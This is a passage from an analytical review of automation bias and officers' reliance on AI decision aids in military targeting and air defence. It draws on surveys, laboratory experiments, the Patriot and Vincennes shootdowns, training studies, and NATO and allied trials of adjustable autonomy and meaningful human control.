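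It is also unclear how far the ratings apply to the "war room" of the paper's title. Lushenko presents them as evidence on trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the officers rated a battlefield technology with a given platform, purpose (such as strikes) and casualty count. He thinks attitudes probably carry over between levels of war because senior officers connect tactics with strategy in their work, and he suggests that researchers who disagree add explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone tests such scenarios, the results apply most directly to equipment used in combat.

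Lushenko reports only limited differences in trust between ranks and attributes this to a strong professional culture among senior officers. But the survey was not well suited to finding a difference, because most participants held neighbouring ranks, from major to colonel or the naval equivalents, and had won places at similar colleges. If they had divided equally into three ranks of about 30, the gap between two ranks' average ratings would have had to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so smaller differences between majors and colonels could easily exist.

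### Cadets, staff-college officers and ground controllers

Stated trust did differ across a wider gap in rank. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at American universities to become officers. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, especially when these contributed most to the mission.

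That willingness could lead a young officer to accept too many false identifications. However, the cadets might have assumed a system that contributed so much to the mission could not be making serious mistakes. They also differed from the senior officers in age, education and experience of command, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. Age alone is a doubtful explanation, because Lushenko also cites research in which people born between 1997 and 2007 were sceptical of AI. Higher stated trust does not necessarily make cadets more gullible, since those at West Point seldom followed wrong advice in the aircraft task.

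*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. Lushenko later cited their research as evidence that service members want some help from AI but do not want to hand decisions over to it entirely. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Lushenko and Henschke, Sparrow warns against deferring to "digital natives". People who have used computers since childhood may understand them better, or may have stopped noticing problems that an older person would question, and a higher trust rating among cadets could reflect either.

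Lushenko, Miron and colleagues (2025) studied senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College and found that their attitudes to military AI depended on largely the same factors as those of American officers. This suggests that the American results are not just a product of American military culture. Both groups consisted of senior officers at staff colleges, though, so their agreement is not evidence of what sergeants or lieutenants think.

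Macdonald and Schneider (2019) studied people much closer to combat, including the controllers and observers on the ground who direct air strikes for troops. These controllers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Lushenko notes that drone operators disputed the findings. The preference may have little to do with trust in software, because a person remotely flies a drone such as the Reaper and makes the targeting decisions. The controllers may have wanted a pilot who could see the ground or shared some of the danger. Still, the result suggests that people judge a tool differently when their own side is in immediate danger, a situation that ground controllers face more often than colonels at a war college do.

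### Supporting a tool without trusting it

Officers can publicly support software more than they trust it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate survey at the same two colleges. One group of officers read about an AI-enabled technology in general terms. Four other groups read that it was used for either battlefield or strategic decisions, with either human or machine oversight.

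Trust was 18.8% lower than in the general group when a machine oversaw strategic decisions, and 10.5% lower when humans did. But when a machine oversaw battlefield decisions, support for the technology was about 6.5% higher than in the general group, and the officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko thinks they may feel obliged to accept a way of fighting that their leaders regard as the key to winning because it shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it.

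Commanders can reasonably support a tool they do not fully trust, since an unreliable aid may still be better than none. But if a colonel orders a unit to use a targeting aid and keeps any doubts about its accuracy private, lieutenants may infer from the order that the colonel trusts the aid, and may then check it less than the colonel would want.

### Accountability and a second person

Experiments on accountability have tested whether people check automation more when they must answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made participants in a simulated flight task accountable for different aspects of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

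Airline pilots responded differently. In the simulator study that used a false engine-fire message, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also varied whether pilots were accountable for their performance, and it made no significant difference. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so they may take little notice of an experimenter's additional demand. But those who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors, although careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

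Officers also carry formal responsibility for their decisions, so reminding them of it may change little. What their superiors hold them to account for probably matters more. A superior who asks only how many names they have worked through on a list like Lavender's makes them accountable for speed, which gives them a reason to skip the check.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000) that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not reported, and as likely to follow its wrong directions. If each person missed half of an aid's errors and the two checked independently, both would miss only a quarter. A chain of command automatically adds a second person, so the lack of any such benefit matters for military use. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001) reports that the bias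 also persisted in crews of professional pilots.

Crews and individuals had similar error rates, so the second person's check was far from independent. Both people may trust the same display, or each may leave the checking to the other. Neither study was about military rank, which could make the second check less or more effective. A lieutenant who notices an error may hesitate to contradict a colonel who has already accepted the aid's answer, but a colonel can also order someone to check the raw data separately and report before anyone sees the recommendation.

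### Whether advice from AI reduces the sense of responsibility

If people who feel accountable check more, it matters whether software makes them feel less responsible. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2025) studied this with military cadets, who played drone operators deciding whether to attack given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets received input from either an aggressive or a conservative AI, and this input influenced their decisions in morally difficult situations.

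The researchers measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its results, both explicitly and implicitly. The explicit measure was how responsible participants said they felt. In a common implicit measure, people estimate the time between an action and its result. They tend to perceive a shorter interval when they feel they caused the result.

Explicit responsibility fell when the cadets interacted with either AI, but implicit agency rose in the morally difficult situations. These results need not conflict, since a cadet can feel strongly that they launched the attack and still think the AI shares the blame. The fall in responsibility with both AIs suggests that the presence of advice mattered, whether the advice favoured attacking or holding back.

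Together, the cadets' and pilots' results suggest that advice from software could reduce an officer's sense of responsibility and so lead to less checking. But the evidence for each step comes from different people doing different tasks, and nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence. The cadets also faced a moral choice between killing enemies and protecting civilians, so a change in their decisions is not necessarily an error. Their experience also does not predict how much responsibility a colonel would feel after approving a recommendation that several subordinates had already accepted.

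### What a comparison of ranks would need

No experiment seems to have compared how often officers of different ranks follow an aid's right and wrong advice. Lushenko's surveys compared what senior officers and cadets said about imaginary systems. The experiments that gave military participants advice mostly tested cadets or did not report results by rank.

A proper comparison would give lieutenants, majors and colonels the same cases and the same aid, with errors they could detect from the available data. Officers would answer before seeing the advice, as in the standard trial. Those first answers would also show whether senior officers were more accurate unaided. Without them, colonels who rejected more advice because they were better at the task might seem averse to machines.

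The experiment would also have to separate rank from what usually comes with it. Colonels differ from lieutenants in age and experience, but researchers can assign roles and information at random. *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* describes an experiment that tested civilians and officer cadets as both agents and commanders. Similarly, in a reliance experiment, half the lieutenants and half the colonels could work at the console while the rest approved summaries. If both ranks missed more errors when working from summaries, distance from the data would matter more than rank.

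Experiments could test a superior's influence in a similar way. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* describes an experiment in which either a ranked officer or a civilian experimenter ordered participants to give another person a painful shock. Experimenters could tell some participants that their commander had endorsed a decision aid, and give others the same recommendations without the endorsement. Varying the blame for mistaken overrides would show whether officers follow an aid because they believe it or because following it is safer for their careers.

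Such an experiment would need many officers. Suppose one rank gives up 10% of its right answers after wrong advice and another gives up 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 200 trials per rank in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer. If officers are right in 75% of cases, the aid is wrong in 20%, and the officers' errors are independent of the aid's, 15% of trials qualify, so an officer who completes 20 trials provides three. Each rank would need about 67 officers, and in practice more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Three ranks would require at least 200 officers, about twice as many as Lushenko surveyed at the war colleges.

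A finding of no difference would need just as much care. When Tossell and colleagues compared robot and human advisers, they treated any difference below 0.75 points on a five-point scale as too small to matter in practice. For lethal targets, the limit would have to be much stricter, since one extra wrong approval in every hundred could mean the death of a family. Even then, testing officers one at a time would miss cases where a lieutenant accepts a wrong label and passes it to a colonel as a human judgement. To measure that, researchers would have to plant an error at the console and see whether anyone further up the chain catches it.

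## Training and procedures that change reliance

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews trusted their Patriot air-defence system when it was wrong and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* acted against correct data from their own system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues attribute both errors partly to how each service trained and staffed its crews. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify and fire at targets with or without human approval. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgement. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify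 each track, and a training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty.

### How the Patriot crews came to fire

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the launch; in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both shootdowns. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years and, after 2003, led the Army's efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant.

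The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second check before any further launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but had the launchers put on standby. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

A Patriot battery shot down the F-18 under this new procedure. Electromagnetic interference had made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and detected the F-18 instead.

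In the F-18 case, the officer did not know, or had forgotten, what his order would make the system do. He did not mean to accept a recommendation to fire, so the loss was not a simple commission error. Either scepticism about the missile track or a better grasp of the system's modes might have stopped him. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which blamed Patriot's displays, protocols and software as well as its operating philosophy, so better training alone might not have saved either aircraft.

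### What the two cases can show

Both cases are good evidence that a person who can stop a launch may fail to do so. According to Kahn and colleagues, an operator confirmed the wrong identification in some of the 2003 incidents. The *Vincennes* case also shows that a service that puts human judgement first can still shoot down an airliner.

The cases do not show which service's approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues chose them because they ended badly, and a fair comparison would also need the engagements each service's crews handled well. Hawley counts the two shootdowns among 11 Patriot missile engagements in the 2003 war. If those 11 were a random sample, the true rate of such shootdowns could be anywhere from 2% to 52%, and there is no matching figure for Aegis. The circumstances also differed. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack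 that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

The Navy manual that warned sailors about faulty equipment dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* fired, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. The manual also required sailors to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and the aircraft did not send the correct reply, so its warning about equipment did not amount to caution about firing.

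It is also unclear whether the crew of the *Vincennes* weighed the system's information and rejected it. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending and did not seem to recognise what the system showed. Training operators to trust Aegis would not necessarily help those who misread it under stress.

### What supervising an automated system demands

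Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe how automation turns operators into supervisors. Operators who direct each engagement by hand keep up with the air picture as they work, but supervisors must make a constant effort to track what is on the radar, what it means and where it will go next, even though the system may need no help for hours. Hawley and colleagues warn that supervisors lose this awareness and that their manual skills decay. Hawley wrote the first version of the paper in 1992, before the shootdowns, so its warnings are not hindsight. The Army ignored his advice, however, which may have influenced his later account of the shootdowns.

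After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time. Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex system reliably.

He also rejects the common belief that more automation requires less training. An operator who steps in only when something goes wrong must understand how the system reaches its conclusions and practice on the rare, confusing cases in which it fails. Simulators help only to a limited extent because extreme situations are hard to train for. Yet after Patriot's success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

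Since 2003, the Army has added incidents like the two shootdowns to the course, and instructors teach trainees how to query the system to check its classification of a track. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved to other posts before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not trained for.

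### Letting trainees see the aid fail

One remedy is to let trainees see the aid fail before they come to depend on it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid sounded an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training.

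In the test, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. The students who had only heard the warning usually missed it too, while most of those who had seen such failures in training noticed it. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, because the first group had learned from the earlier failure.

The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and about 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. By then, all the students had experienced two missed alarms. They had learned to watch for faults that the aid missed, but not to question its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Wrong diagnoses in training led people to check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to monitor the system more closely when no alarm was sounding.

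In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested how an automated aid's wrong diagnoses affected 88 students. Half saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then received either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

| Experiment | Failure seen earlier | Later error | Without that experience | With it |
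|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms | Overlooked the next missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms | Followed a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues | A wrong diagnosis | Followed another wrong diagnosis | 20% (9 of 44) | 5% (2 of 44) |

The effects are large, but the experiments had few participants. In the larger experiment, an exact test gives p = 0.049, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The direction of the effect is more dependable than its size, because the rates vary widely between similar experiments. Among students who had not already encountered a wrong diagnosis, about 74% followed one in the 2008 experiment and 20% in the 2012 experiment.

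The main lesson for an air-defence course is that trainees need to see each kind of failure. Exercises in which the system fails to detect a missile may teach a crew to scan the radar, but not to doubt a "hostile" label on an airliner. The F-18 case involved a third kind of failure, in which the system displayed a track where no object existed. Training that doesn't cover every kind of failure may also explain why Patriot crews still had trouble with unfamiliar situations after the Army added the 2003 incidents to their training.

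### Teaching people about automation bias

A lecture on automation bias is cheaper than an exercise full of planted errors, but a warning alone may not get officers to check the software. The students in the 2008 experiment had all received such a warning, yet 80% of those who had only the warning overlooked the first alarm the aid missed. They knew the aid could fail, but their practice with it had led them to expect it to work.

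The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the results on failure exposure if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 students who had already experienced a wrong diagnosis still followed the next wrong one. A service can reasonably expect training to reduce commission errors, but it shouldn't approve a system on the assumption that trained officers will catch every mistake.

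Broader education in AI might do more than a warning, but the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues did not test the effect of teaching.

### Answering before seeing the advice

A headquarters could also hide the aid's answer until the officer has recorded their own. The officer then has to look at the evidence, and a wrong recommendation will usually appear as a disagreement with the officer's answer instead of as the only answer on the screen. Staff can also use the procedure to focus checking on the cases that need it most.

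In an invented example, an officer and an automated aid each identify 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile. The officer is right in 75% of cases and the aid in 90%, and their errors are independent, so they disagree on 30 aircraft on average. If a first answer takes 20 seconds and a full check takes two minutes, answering first and checking only the disagreements takes 93 minutes, while checking every recommendation takes 200. With perfect checks, the officer would catch 7.5 of the aid's 10 errors on average. The officer would miss the other 2.5 because both gave the same wrong answer.

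The benefit depends on how the officer resolves the disagreements. An officer who settles them by tossing a coin would judge an average of 82.5 aircraft correctly, fewer than the 90 they would get right by accepting every recommendation. Recording an answer may also make people more attached to it, particularly if a superior can later see that they changed their mind.

Having people answer before they see a machine's advice does not reliably stop them from deferring to it. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone task answered first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Because everyone answered first, as in other standard trials, the experiment cannot show how many more would have followed the robot if they had heard its opinion at the start. Measuring the procedure's effect would require showing half the participants the advice from the beginning.

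### Forced checks and adversarial questions

A forced check blocks approval until the officer has looked at specified evidence. For example, the software might not accept "engage" until the officer has opened the aircraft's height and course. This helps people who would otherwise not look at the evidence, but the experiments with the life-support system suggest that many errors have other causes.

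| Experiment | People who followed a wrong diagnosis | Share who had not checked everything necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | About 17 | 80% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 | 39% (7 people) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 | 55% (6 people) |

The last column shows the largest share of errors that a forced check could have prevented, assuming that everyone would have noticed the contradiction if made to look. The other people who made these errors had already opened every reading they needed. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants who detected the wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

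In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as participants had made their decision and asked what they had seen. Five people had followed the aid's wrong diagnosis after checking everything, and four of them could not correctly recall the evidence. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was actually much lower.

A stricter check could require the officer to type in a reading, such as whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, and compare the entry with the sensor data. Having officers say the reading aloud might not be enough, since the crew of the *Vincennes* reported a descent when the aircraft was climbing. Even the stricter check would catch only a misreading of the data, because a correct reading of a faulty sensor would still match the sensor data.

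The standby procedure for Patriot launchers forced a pause before launch, but it failed as a check because the step that ended the pause also allowed the system to fire. A safer procedure would have separated the order to prepare from the permission to launch, and would have required someone to state what evidence besides the track indicated a missile.

Adversarial questions are meant to make people look for evidence against the aid. A second officer might ask, "If this were an airliner, what would we expect to see?" and then look for a steady climb along a civil air route. Such questions could help someone who has seen contradictory data and explained them away, which a forced check would not. They could also restore some of the discussion that automation tends to suppress. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which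 flight crews using electronic checklists with automated cues followed wrong cues more often than crews using paper checklists, and talked less before deciding.

Broader research on automation bias in modern workplaces also supports making people do some of the checking. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed this research in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias, whereas putting more effort into verification has reduced complacency towards wrong advice. They therefore recommend explanations that encourage people to verify the answer independently. An air-defence display, for example, might show the relevant readings and prompt the officer to identify which would be unusual for an airliner, instead of listing reasons for a "hostile" label.

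However, questions can become as routine as clicks. An officer who asks the same question before every launch will soon get a standard reply, and Hawley's criticism of rote drills would then apply to questioning the machine too. Questions about the particular aircraft should work better, but they require a colleague who knows enough to think of them and has time to ask.

### Slower decisions, rejected advice and fading gains

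After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, imposed the strictest procedure by barring batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to wait for permission. Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of action and that only luck kept Iraq from firing more missiles at the forces Patriot protected. He supports a high level of automation against large numbers of incoming missiles, because crews who insist on controlling too much could be overwhelmed.

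Training that makes people suspicious can also lead them to reject good advice, as the false warning did in Daly's AWACS experiment. Seeing a real failure changes behaviour more selectively, but it still damages trust. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a single wrong diagnosis at the start sharply reduced trust, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for it.

Students who had seen that early failure kept checking even as their trust recovered. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92% among the other students, and did not take significantly longer. This is encouraging, but the session lasted only about two hours, and a count of commission errors cannot show whether these students also became more likely to reject correct diagnoses.

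It is not known how long the habit of checking would last in a unit. An officer who finishes a course with planted errors and then works for a year with an aid that is right 99% of the time sees evidence every day that checking is unnecessary. Hay also notes that nobody yet knows how automation bias will appear in Army units under the stress of combat, and he wants the Army to test soldiers who are tired and short of sleep. A habit observed in rested students over two hours may not last through a week of poor sleep.

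Repeating the exercise would help, although soldiers expect planted errors in a scheduled exercise. Planting them during real operations would keep a crew alert on ordinary days, but it would be riskier. A false track in a live battery could lead to a launch, and a crew that has learned to suspect a test might hesitate over a real missile.

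## Adjustable autonomy in NATO and allied trials

An officer rarely has time to question every recommendation the software makes, but one who questions none provides no check on it. In much allied research, commanders or operators try to address this before the mission by deciding which tasks the software may do alone, which need a person's consent and which only people may do. The operator can change these permissions during the mission. Researchers call this approach adjustable autonomy and the set of permissions a working agreement.

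IMPACT, an American prototype station for controlling many uncrewed vehicles, uses such agreements. Its task manager displays two queues, one for the operator and one for the software. The agreement determines which tasks go to the software and under what conditions, and the operator can move tasks between queues at any time.

### A working agreement for guarding a harbour

In this invented example, one operator guards a harbour with drones, boats and ground robots, and fog comes in halfway through the shift. The agreement might change as follows.

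| Task | In clear weather | In fog |
|---|---|---|
| Planning patrol routes | Software alone | Software alone |
| Identifying boats from camera images | Software alone | Software proposes, operator consents |
| Sending a vehicle to follow a boat | Software acts unless the operator objects | Software proposes, operator consents |
| Firing a weapon | People only | People only |

Fog makes the cameras less reliable but doesn't affect the route planner, so the operator takes back only the tasks that depend on the cameras. Lee and See would call this high functional and temporal specificity. An operator without an agreement might distrust the whole system once the fog arrived, or keep accepting its identifications because they had been right all morning.

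A simple calculation can help decide which tasks need consent. Let *e* be the software's error rate on a task, *d* the share of errors that a check catches, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of a check. Consent is worth requiring when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and catches half the errors, and a wrong identification wastes 30 minutes of work. If the software misidentifies 1% of boats in clear weather, a check saves 9 seconds of work on average, less than the 20 seconds it takes. If it misidentifies 10% in fog, a check saves 90 seconds. The formula should not be used to decide who may fire a weapon, because the law and the need for someone to answer for the decision matter there as well as the expected loss.

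Such an agreement sets when operators may rely on the automation without changing how much they trust it. An operator who trusts the camera software completely must still approve its identifications in fog. The people who write the agreement also have time to study test results, unlike an operator with forty tracks on the screen.

The weak point is *d*, the share of errors that checks catch, which few services are likely to know for their own operators. The agreement specifies who must consent but not how carefully that person must look, and operators who approve recommendations under it can make the same commission errors as anyone else. If checks in fog caught only a tenth of the errors, each check would save 18 seconds and would no longer be worth doing.

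Someone also has to notice when conditions change. Fog is easy to see, but an enemy's decoys may fool the cameras without any visible sign, and the agreement would still let the software identify boats alone. Tasks can also go missing between the queues, because IMPACT picks up some of them from chat messages, which it can misread. An operator who has handed over the job of answering a commander's questions may not notice that one of them never reached the software's queue.

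Adjustable permissions can also confuse people about what the system will do next. Four tasks with three settings each allow 81 combinations, and an officer who takes over mid-shift has to learn which one is in force. The Patriot battery that shot down the F-18 fired because an officer misjudged what a single order would do in one mode.

### What the NATO groups built and tested

HFM-247, a multinational research group in NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), studied human-autonomy teaming, the attempt to make automation work with people more as a colleague would. *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a NASA technical update for the group, describes the aim as calibrated trust. Automation that shows the reasoning behind its recommendations should earn more trust when trust is appropriate and less when it is not, so that people can focus their supervision on the functions that need it. The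 agent-transparency experiments with planners only partly support this.

NASA also built a system to try the idea. *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, its chapter for the group's report, describes an automated flight planner at a ground station, with features based on three principles: two-way communication, transparent automation and an interface that the operator directs. The project aimed to demonstrate and evaluate these principles in aviation. Finding that people can work with such features would not show how often they accept a wrong recommendation, and following civil flights is a very different task from choosing targets.

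Later NATO work shifted the emphasis from teaming to meaningful human control, the requirement that people actually control what an autonomous system does rather than just formally approve it. A second group, HFM-330, studied what this requirement should mean. NATO released the group's report on 14 January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). According to Nordic Defence Sector, the report starts from broad agreement that such control is necessary but differing views on what it involves in practice.

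The group concluded that meaningful control depends on a socio-technical system, which includes the people, their training and their procedures as well as the software, rather than being a simple attribute that a system has or lacks. This fits the evidence on the Patriot shootdowns. It also makes control harder to test, because a service cannot certify the software once and assume that every crew using it will have the same control.

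*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a British paper that builds on the group's four years of work, connects this idea to the division of tasks. It describes teams in which designers assign functions to people or to AI according to objectives that include performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments. These objectives can conflict. The harbour formula covers only performance, but a service might require consent for a task that software does better if its legal advisers want a person to make the judgement.

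Measurement has lagged behind the concepts. In its summary of a 2024 Amsterdam symposium on human control in information warfare, NATO STO still called for "robust evaluation metrics". Dutch researchers have proposed some of the missing methods. Van Diggelen, who chairs several NATO groups on the subject, and his colleagues set out ways to analyse, design and evaluate human control over military AI. *Team Metrics* (2024), a paper from the same symposium, covers how to monitor teams in which several people control several drones, to ensure they oversee the automation adequately. A team could score well on such measures and still accept wrong advice, unless the measures include how its members respond to known errors.

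Recent work at NATO's specialist centres remains mostly conceptual too. JAPCC's *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming* (2025) explores how people and machines could share C2 at the operational level, where headquarters plan whole campaigns. JAPCC, an air-power centre in Germany, wrote it with NATO C2COE, the alliance's C2 centre in the Netherlands. C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (January 2026), an article based on a workshop, names trust, training, knowledge of the system and cultural change as essential to good teamwork. Workshop participants' opinions about what makes officers trust software don't show whether that trust matches the software's reliability.

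### One operator and seventeen vehicles

The largest allied test of this kind of control took place at Jervis Bay, Australia, in November 2018, during the Autonomous Warrior exercise. Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States took part, according to a notice from the British defence laboratory Dstl, *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory participates in the latest unmanned systems military* (2018). They used Allied IMPACT (AIM), shared control software developed from the American station. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that the software combined 22 components from 14 organisations in all five countries.

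One component combined intelligence with simulations of how a threat might behave to recommend areas to search. Another briefed the operator through a virtual human figure and, on request, could explain a recommendation or show where information had come from. Because asking takes attention, a busy operator would probably see fewer explanations than participants did in experiments that displayed the reasons automatically.

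The team ran six live trials and seven simulated ones. In the live trials, an operator experienced with AIM controlled the vehicles in missions to counter smugglers, protect a unit and defend a base, while seven military experts from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States watched and rated the system. In the simulated trials, which lasted an hour each, the experts operated AIM themselves and had to deal with 35 tasks.

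| What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Vehicles managed by one operator | 17, of which 6 were real |
| Share of the mission completed | More than 92% on average |
| Response time to intruders | 100.5 seconds on average |
| Response time to a commander's questions | 69 seconds on average |
| Accuracy of answers to those questions | More than 95% |
| Awareness of the situation | "High" overall |
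| Trust and quality of teaming | "Varied somewhat" |

These are good results for a prototype assembled from so many parts. One person could run a large mixed fleet and keep a commander informed with an acceptable workload, although operators dropped some of the less valuable tasks. Operators faced 35 tasks in an hour, or one every 103 seconds, and spending two minutes checking each would have taken 70 minutes. They could keep up only by handling many tasks quickly or leaving them to the software, as the system's designers intended.

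The results provide little evidence about automation bias because Pongracic and colleagues do not report how often operators accepted or overrode AIM's recommendations, or how often those recommendations were wrong. The accuracy of above 95% is for the operator and the software together, and could occur whether the operator caught several software errors or the software made none. AIM logged the missions in detail for later review, so the organisers of a similar trial could measure reliance by planting errors and recording how operators responded.

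The team did rate trust, including "calibrated trust" as one of nine aspects of teaming, but in the live trials these ratings came from people watching somebody else use the system. Pongracic and colleagues think trust varied because the system was immature, because the experts did not fully understand it, or both. The two explanations call for different remedies. If AIM was unreliable, the sceptical experts may have been the best calibrated, and more training designed to raise their trust would have made their calibration worse. One expert asked for more practice "to build proficiency and trust", but with an immature system, greater proficiency might well lead an operator to trust it less.

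Six of the seven experts saw great value in the concept for future operations, and all seven thought it could shorten responses to new events. Because the sample is small, the six-of-seven result is compatible with anything from 42% to almost 100% support among similar experts. The team did not report a comparison with the same missions under older control software, so the expected savings in time and staff are opinions.

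Canadian researchers also relied on expert opinion. Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021) propose a model of trust called IMPACTS, not to be confused with the control station of a similar name. It lists seven characteristics a system needs for people to trust it: intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. They used the model to design an aid for engaging targets, and experts who took part in a large exercise gave positive feedback. But gaining trust is different from calibrating it, since experts could like an aid that communicates well and adapts to its user even if its target recommendations were often wrong.

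### Whether nations differ in reliance

Several nations used the same software at Autonomous Warrior, but seven experts from four countries are too few to show national differences, since at least one country had only one expert. Other comparisons between countries have different problems. The Israeli and Australian experiments on lethal targets used different tasks and kinds of advice. Horowitz and Kahn gave people in nine countries the same task, which is a better design, but they tested the public. Lushenko and colleagues compared the attitudes of senior British and American officers but not their reliance.

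No experiment seems to have given officers from several NATO countries the same cases and the same aid. Canadian and British officers took part in DASH 3, an American Air Force experiment covered in the next section, but taking part in the same exercise is not enough to make their reliance comparable. A difference between, say, Dutch and German officers would also be hard to interpret unless the researchers matched them by experience, because officers from one country may have used similar software for years.

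### Advice from an ally's aid

In a coalition, differences between the aids may matter more than differences between the officers. Suppose a Dutch officer receives a track that an American aid has labelled hostile. The officer may not know how often the aid is right, where the Americans tested it, or whether they set it to avoid false alarms or to avoid misses. The two forces might also define the label differently. One could use it for an aircraft that matches an enemy type, and the other for an aircraft that meets the conditions for opening fire.

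If an ally provides no test record for the aid, the officer has to estimate its reliability, which participants in the Canadian experiment with rifle-mounted devices found difficult. The estimate improves slowly with experience. After ten correct labels in a row, the officer still cannot rule out with 95% confidence that the aid is wrong in a quarter of cases. Ruling out an error rate above 3% takes about 100 correct labels in a row, and the officer has to verify each one.

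It is hard to predict whether an officer without the record would rely on the aid too much or too little. An ally's assurance that its aid "passed testing" might make the officer rely on it more, even if the tests took place in another climate against other aircraft. A similar description had that effect on the West Point cadets. Lushenko's survey of American officers suggests that the aid's nationality may matter little, but the survey included no questions about advice from a foreign system.

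Agreement between two nations' aids can also be weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose half of all tracks are hostile and each aid is right 80% of the time. If both label a track hostile and their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is 94%. If both use the same radar feed and always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 80%. An officer who may fire only above 90% should fire in the first case and wait in the second, but the screen could look identical in both.

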